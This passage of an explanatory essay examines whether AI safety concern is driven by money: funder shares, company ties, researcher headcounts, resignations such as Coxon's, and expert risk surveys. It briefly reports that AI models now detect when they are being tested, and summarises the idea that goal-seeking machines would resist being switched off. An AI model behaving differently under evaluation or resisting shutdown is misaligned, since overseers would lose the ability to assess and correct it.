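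Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". According to Transformer, she and other opponents of building advanced AI are unlikely to receive much of the new Anthropic money. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, so it had little to gain by raising the subject. However, a refusal is weak evidence of motive, because a funder might think that street protests don't work or that a group is badly run.

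Other grants count against Elmore's explanation. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors take advice on grants from one panel of evaluators, expects to give away about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, are among its funders. The fifteen evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to ban what Anthropic does.

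Funders can also punish people for what they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a recommended grant over statements by the recipient that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund says it does not want to work with people who advocate violence, which is a reasonable rule. But a few donors provide most of the field's money, so a researcher who loses one may not find another. The fund also asked only nine outside organisations for opinions on contested grants that year, including FAR.AI, which receives money from the fund.

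Coefficient Giving says it now wants to help found more organisations, especially ones led by people who leave the frontier companies. In a published appeal for more funders, it conceded that it provides a large share of the field's money and asked others to correct its blind spots. Its share was 72% of the total in the table in 2025 and should fall to 54% in 2026, mostly because the OpenAI Foundation and Longview are giving more.

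### Groups that refuse company money

Organisations that test AI models or report on them have the most to lose if people think a company has bought them. Their rules differ a great deal:

| Organisation | What it does | Rule on money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models | Refuses companies, their executives and the people it deals with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center | Pays for journalism about AI, including Transformer | Refuses frontier companies and, for now, their employees |
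| Astralis Foundation | Makes grants in Europe and Asia | Refuses major AI companies, their employees and governments |
| Epoch AI | Measures progress in AI | Accepts money from AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | Research and public argument | No published rule on donations from companies' staff |

Epoch's experience shows why such rules matter. In late 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems until after OpenAI had announced an impressive score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch apologised for not being more open. Nothing suggests that its results were wrong, but outsiders had good reason to wonder whether they were.

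A rule against company money does not remove every conflict of interest. METR can refuse a donation from an Anthropic executive and still take a grant from a fund the executive has donated to. Astralis partly deals with this by pooling money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and by refusing donations from company staff. Keeping such rules will mean turning down a larger share of the available money as more of it comes from Anthropic's staff.

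Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and fierce critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he mostly trusts Anthropic's employees to honour their pledges, but that they would find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry accountable. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that those reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Yet Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to such reviewers. A charity that relies on those donations may depend on Anthropic's share price even if it owns no shares.

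### Politico and the funding map

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for people to work on AI policy inside the American government. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Critics told Politico that the fellows would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that would benefit companies connected with Open Philanthropy, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not choose fellows for their opinions about AI risk.

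Politico's facts are good evidence that one donor had unusual access to the people writing the rules. They are weaker evidence of capture, because congressional offices have little money to hire experts and often borrow staff whose salaries somebody else pays. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific society, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This gave the companies a more direct route into Congress than going through the safety movement.

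In late 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, mapped the organisations concerned with existential risk. She concluded that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into them, mainly from Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. In her view, a handful of rich people built the field rather than it growing naturally. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* introduced a public database with a much larger total. It had already recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, some of it estimated. The database listed more than 700 funders, most of them very small compared with Coefficient.

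Weiss-Blatt is right that the number of organisations warning about AI is a poor measure of how many people reached that opinion independently. Twenty institutes funded by one donor do not provide twenty separate confirmations that the danger is real. But foundations often build fields before the public or the universities take an interest. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for much of the early work in molecular biology in the 1930s, and its director of natural sciences gave the subject its name. That money expanded the field but had no bearing on whether the biologists were right.

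Berger defends such giving on the grounds that philanthropy should support causes with a strong moral case, even when most people would not vote for them and no market would pay for them. He told Smith that safety groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. By his own account, a few rich people did create much of this field.

### Safety, ethics and the companies' own research

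The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about twelve times what all the funders in the table gave to AI safety in the whole year. AI companies don't publish how much of their research spending goes to safety, so it isn't known whether outside donors pay for most safety research. If the companies regarded the safety movement as advertising, other people were paying for nearly all of it.

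Groups that study AI's present harms have much less money than safety groups do. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better. The money covers education and the arts as well as research on harm. It comes to $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what safety funders gave in 2025. Timnit Gebru's institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million, about a twentieth of what Redwood alone is due to receive over two years.

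Funders of AI ethics work also have ties to the industry. Mozilla's browser business, for example, earns most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Few people conclude from this that Mozilla's worries about AI are marketing for Google.

The difference in funding supports the complaint that donors have neglected present harms from AI, but not the claim that AI safety took money from work on those harms. Coefficient's other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare, so if Moskovitz and Tuna had not funded AI safety, their $409 million would more likely have gone to malaria nets and campaigns against battery cages than to research on biased hiring software.

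## Where do AI safety researchers work, and what do their careers show?

Donors pay the salaries of many AI safety researchers, but AI companies employ some of the best-known ones and usually give them shares. Critics who think people warn about AI for money can therefore point to this group. Their claim would be stronger if most safety researchers worked for the companies, and if those who did kept quiet whenever they might lose something by speaking up.

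### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed public count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from the 400 he had estimated in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, such as studying how a model works inside, and 500 worked on policy, forecasting or campaigning. Sorted by employer, his list looks like this:

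| Employer | Technical | Other | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 | 17% |
| Governments | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Charities, small companies and others | 332 | 331 | 663 | 61% |

McAleese based his estimates on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and calls them intuitive guesses. His company figures are the least reliable. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and several readers thought these numbers were too low. He also left out people who work on safety only part of the time.

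A later count of safety staff at AI companies was much higher. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson complained that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her total as roughly 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. It also notes that nobody has defined what counts as a safety job. Some of the 373 may work on spam and abuse, and McAleese would not have counted them.

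With Olson's figure in place of McAleese's, the companies would employ a little over a quarter of the field. By either count, most safety researchers don't work for the companies they warn about, though many depend on donors who have owned shares in those companies. Olson's percentage also suggests that the companies spend little on safety relative to how much they talk about it.

MATS, a leading training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for 12 weeks. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that 446 people had taken part over four years, that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. A survey of 123 alumni in late 2025 had similar results, but MATS (2026) warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The 80% figure also includes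 both charity staff and members of AI companies' safety teams, so we can't tell from it how many graduates own shares in AI companies.

Few graduates seem to go straight into making AI more powerful. An earlier report, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, lists three who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text.

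### 80,000 Hours and the case for joining

The charity 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. It grew out of effective altruism, and most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. For years it encouraged people with the right skills to join DeepMind or OpenAI. In 2018 it interviewed Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, who had left doctoral programmes for Google's AI laboratory and OpenAI, and it published a guide for others who wanted to do the same. It reasoned that somebody has to work on safety at the companies building the most powerful models, and that worried employees might change a company from within.

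80,000 Hours became more cautious in its advice as the AI companies grew. In 2022 it published anonymous answers from AI safety experts on whether people who want to reduce the danger from AI should take jobs that make it more capable, and the experts disagreed sharply. It later told readers that a job at a leading AI company could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on the role. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who invented the Secular Solstice, asked it to remove OpenAI from its job board. 80,000 Hours refused, but said it would list only OpenAI jobs that dealt with safety or security.

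Other members of the movement had complained earlier. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a letter to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that its job board listed under "AI Safety". The letter argues that OpenAI's push for bigger models had led Google and others to compete with it, that Anthropic was going the same way, and that the board did not warn applicants of this. Some of the listed jobs looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety research.

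Safety research can also improve commercial products, which makes the argument hard to settle. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, showed how to train an AI by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped to start the commercial race. Christiano replied in 2023 that the method had probably sped up AI development a little, but that companies would soon have found something similar without it, and that the benefit to safety outweighed the harm.

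Worried employees seem to have changed some company decisions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI's staff also say they helped persuade the company to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. They may be taking too much credit, because executives were also responding to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents.

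Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety standards to compete. Shaya Zarkesh, a former researcher there, told former colleagues in a letter that this may have little effect on companies that don't trust Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, 2026). The writer Connor Williams argues that effective altruists have grown too close to the AI companies to stop them, and that other people should lead the effort (Williams, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026).

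This dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that the movement exists to promote the companies. It is much more consistent with the founding version of the marketing claim, since 80,000 Hours spent years sending the companies talented people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere.

### What people gave up when they left

Leaving a well-paid job over fear of AI is better evidence of sincerity than only saying that AI is frightening, because someone who was pretending would be unlikely to leave. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the person lost or expected to lose.

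Geoffrey Hinton lost little money when he left Google in May 2023. He was 75, had sold his company to Google a decade earlier, and said he was getting too old for technical work anyway. He also said Google had behaved responsibly, so he wasn't leaving in protest. His warning about AI is credible because it reflected badly on his own work, which he told the New York Times part of him regretted.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

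The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, although his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI then promised not to take anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreement. Kokotajlo kept his money, but he expected to lose it when he made his decision, so his case is unusually strong evidence of sincerity.

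Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, and Leike resigned the same spring. He wrote that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Less than two weeks after resigning, Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work. His complaint was specific and OpenAI's promise was on record, so there is no good reason to doubt him, but he gave up little by changing employers. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion when he joined and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so any shares he received and kept would have made him rich.

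Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked on pretraining at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He told Madison Mills of Axios that Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, so he left two months before he would have owned any. If he had stayed, he would have received his first shares shortly before they began trading in November. Most researchers who resigned from Google over safety had been there for years and had presumably received their shares before leaving.

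"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in his resignation post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still owns shares in OpenAI, so he would profit if his warning made AI companies seem more valuable and lose money if it led to the slowdown he was asking for. His post accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build a self-improving superintelligence.

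Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. He did not accuse the company of faking its safety work. He also said that models now detect when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to find out how they will behave. He thought staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that fear to justify pressing ahead.

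### Was Coxon an advocate all along?

The AI developer Ben Goertzel took the story at face value until his son looked into Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a committed advocate who joined the industry, chose his moment and had a well-practised movement to help him. In 2021, before he had worked on any leading language model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics with technology. The college had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. A conservative research group says that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, though Goertzel says he could not confirm the figure.

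Goertzel also notes that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* team. From all this, Goertzel concludes that Coxon joined the companies to change them from inside, as 80,000 Hours advised. A job in pretraining is an odd choice for that, because the work is to make models more capable. Goertzel also has a stake in the debate, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and would not welcome a slowdown.

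If Goertzel is right about Coxon's past, the resignation is weaker evidence about what is happening inside Anthropic, because someone who already feared superintelligence might have resigned eventually whatever he saw there. But Coxon is also more likely to be sincere, because he would have been worried about AI before he had any AI shares. Goertzel himself finds the worry heartfelt. Good timing doesn't make it less so, since sincere campaigners also want people to listen.

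Kokotajlo had also written about AI risk before he joined OpenAI. This is common among people who resign over safety, because those who already worry about AI are more likely both to take safety jobs and to leave them in protest. The number of such resignations is therefore a poor measure of how alarming the work is.

### People who warn and stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to learn how to control a superintelligence. Stanciuc thinks both men expected a less careful rival to take the lead if Anthropic stopped, but Coxon no longer found this enough reason to keep working.

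Several of Coxon's other former colleagues endorsed his concerns, and more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed "pacing the frontier", a petition about the pace of development. Speaking out is less risky for the best researchers than for most workers. According to Curi, companies can't easily replace them and have offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But companies won't tolerate everything, and in October OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had mishandled sensitive information.

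Staying at Anthropic became extremely profitable. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the average employee's holding at more than $40 million. Early staff hold much of the employee stock, so a typical employee has less. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million each, and that 600 hold more than $100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares. Those shares are worth almost $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so a founder who gives away the promised 80% will keep about $4 billion.

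People with that much at stake will tend to be persuaded by arguments for staying, even if they are honest. A sincere believer who accepts those arguments would also stay, so staying is weak evidence about motive.

Statements employees make while still at a company are better evidence. Ten weeks before his employer sold shares to the public, Hubinger announced that it had no plan for superintelligence. A cautious employee would have said nothing. AI shares mostly fell after the chief executives' warnings that month, so it is harder to argue, as someone who believes the hype version might, that Hubinger risked nothing because such statements make the company look powerful.

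Even so, the company can benefit from an employee's sincerity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture in a speech at the Nasdaq on the morning its shares began trading. She could hardly have done so without employees who really worry about safety. Leike's arrival helped Anthropic in a similar way, by suggesting that people who care about safety leave OpenAI for Anthropic. His and Hubinger's sincerity can help the company recruit staff and reassure customers even if neither of them intends it to.

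The advantage may not last. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing and called for a ban on AI that builds better AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

### Are people without a stake less worried?

If AI companies' interests were the main cause of worry about AI, people who don't work for those companies should be much less worried. Surveys can test this only roughly, because they rarely compare answers by employer and almost never record share ownership. The surveys below also used different questions, so their results are not strictly comparable.

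| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they estimated the chance of | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 21% | Machines that outperform people at every task having an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | 5% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI risk | 38% | The future being drastically worse because AI did not do what its users intended | 30% |
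| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI specialists | Volunteers | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | Volunteers | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |

In 2016, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, many of whom work at universities. This was before there was a chatbot industry and seven years before the chief executives signed the extinction statement. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% in 2023, so the publicity of that year doesn't seem to have created researchers' concern.

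Grace's results have two well-known weaknesses. The first is that only about one in seven of the researchers contacted answered the 2023 survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Even if everyone who didn't respond would have put it below 10%, about 6% of all the researchers contacted would still have put it at 10% or more.

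The other weakness is that researchers don't seem to have thought very hard about their numbers. Another version of the 2023 question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer should have been lower than for the broader question, because this version left out every other way AI could cause the same disaster. Instead it was 10%, twice as high.

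Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, sent a survey to about 117 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several charities and university groups, and 44 replied. Their high estimates of the risk are unsurprising, since people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. The replies were spread over several employers and are too few to show much about whether company staff were more or less worried than the rest.

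A 2025 survey by Severin Field is better evidence of how far concern extends beyond the movement. Of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the movement's name for Omohundro's point that machines with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. So at least 57% of the experts agreed without having heard of one of the movement's central ideas. Their concern probably did not come from the movement's writings, though agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a much weaker position than expecting extinction.

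Views did differ by employer in a survey of more than 1,000 American AI experts that the Pew Research Center published in 2025. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The question was about trust rather than extinction, but experts with less of a stake in the companies were more worried about what the companies would do. Among American adults overall, half were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, compared with 15% of the experts.

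The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, are the clearest example of outsiders who worry less. The Forecasting Research Institute paid them to debate with specialists for months, and their median risk estimate ended up at about an eighth of the AI specialists'. Neither group persuaded the other. Most of the superforecasters had no professional interest in AI, which might make them the more neutral judges.

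The superforecasters' predictions of how fast AI would improve have so far been less accurate than the specialists'. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. Both groups were too sceptical. Having no stake in AI did not make the superforecasters more accurate, and they may also have known less about the subject.
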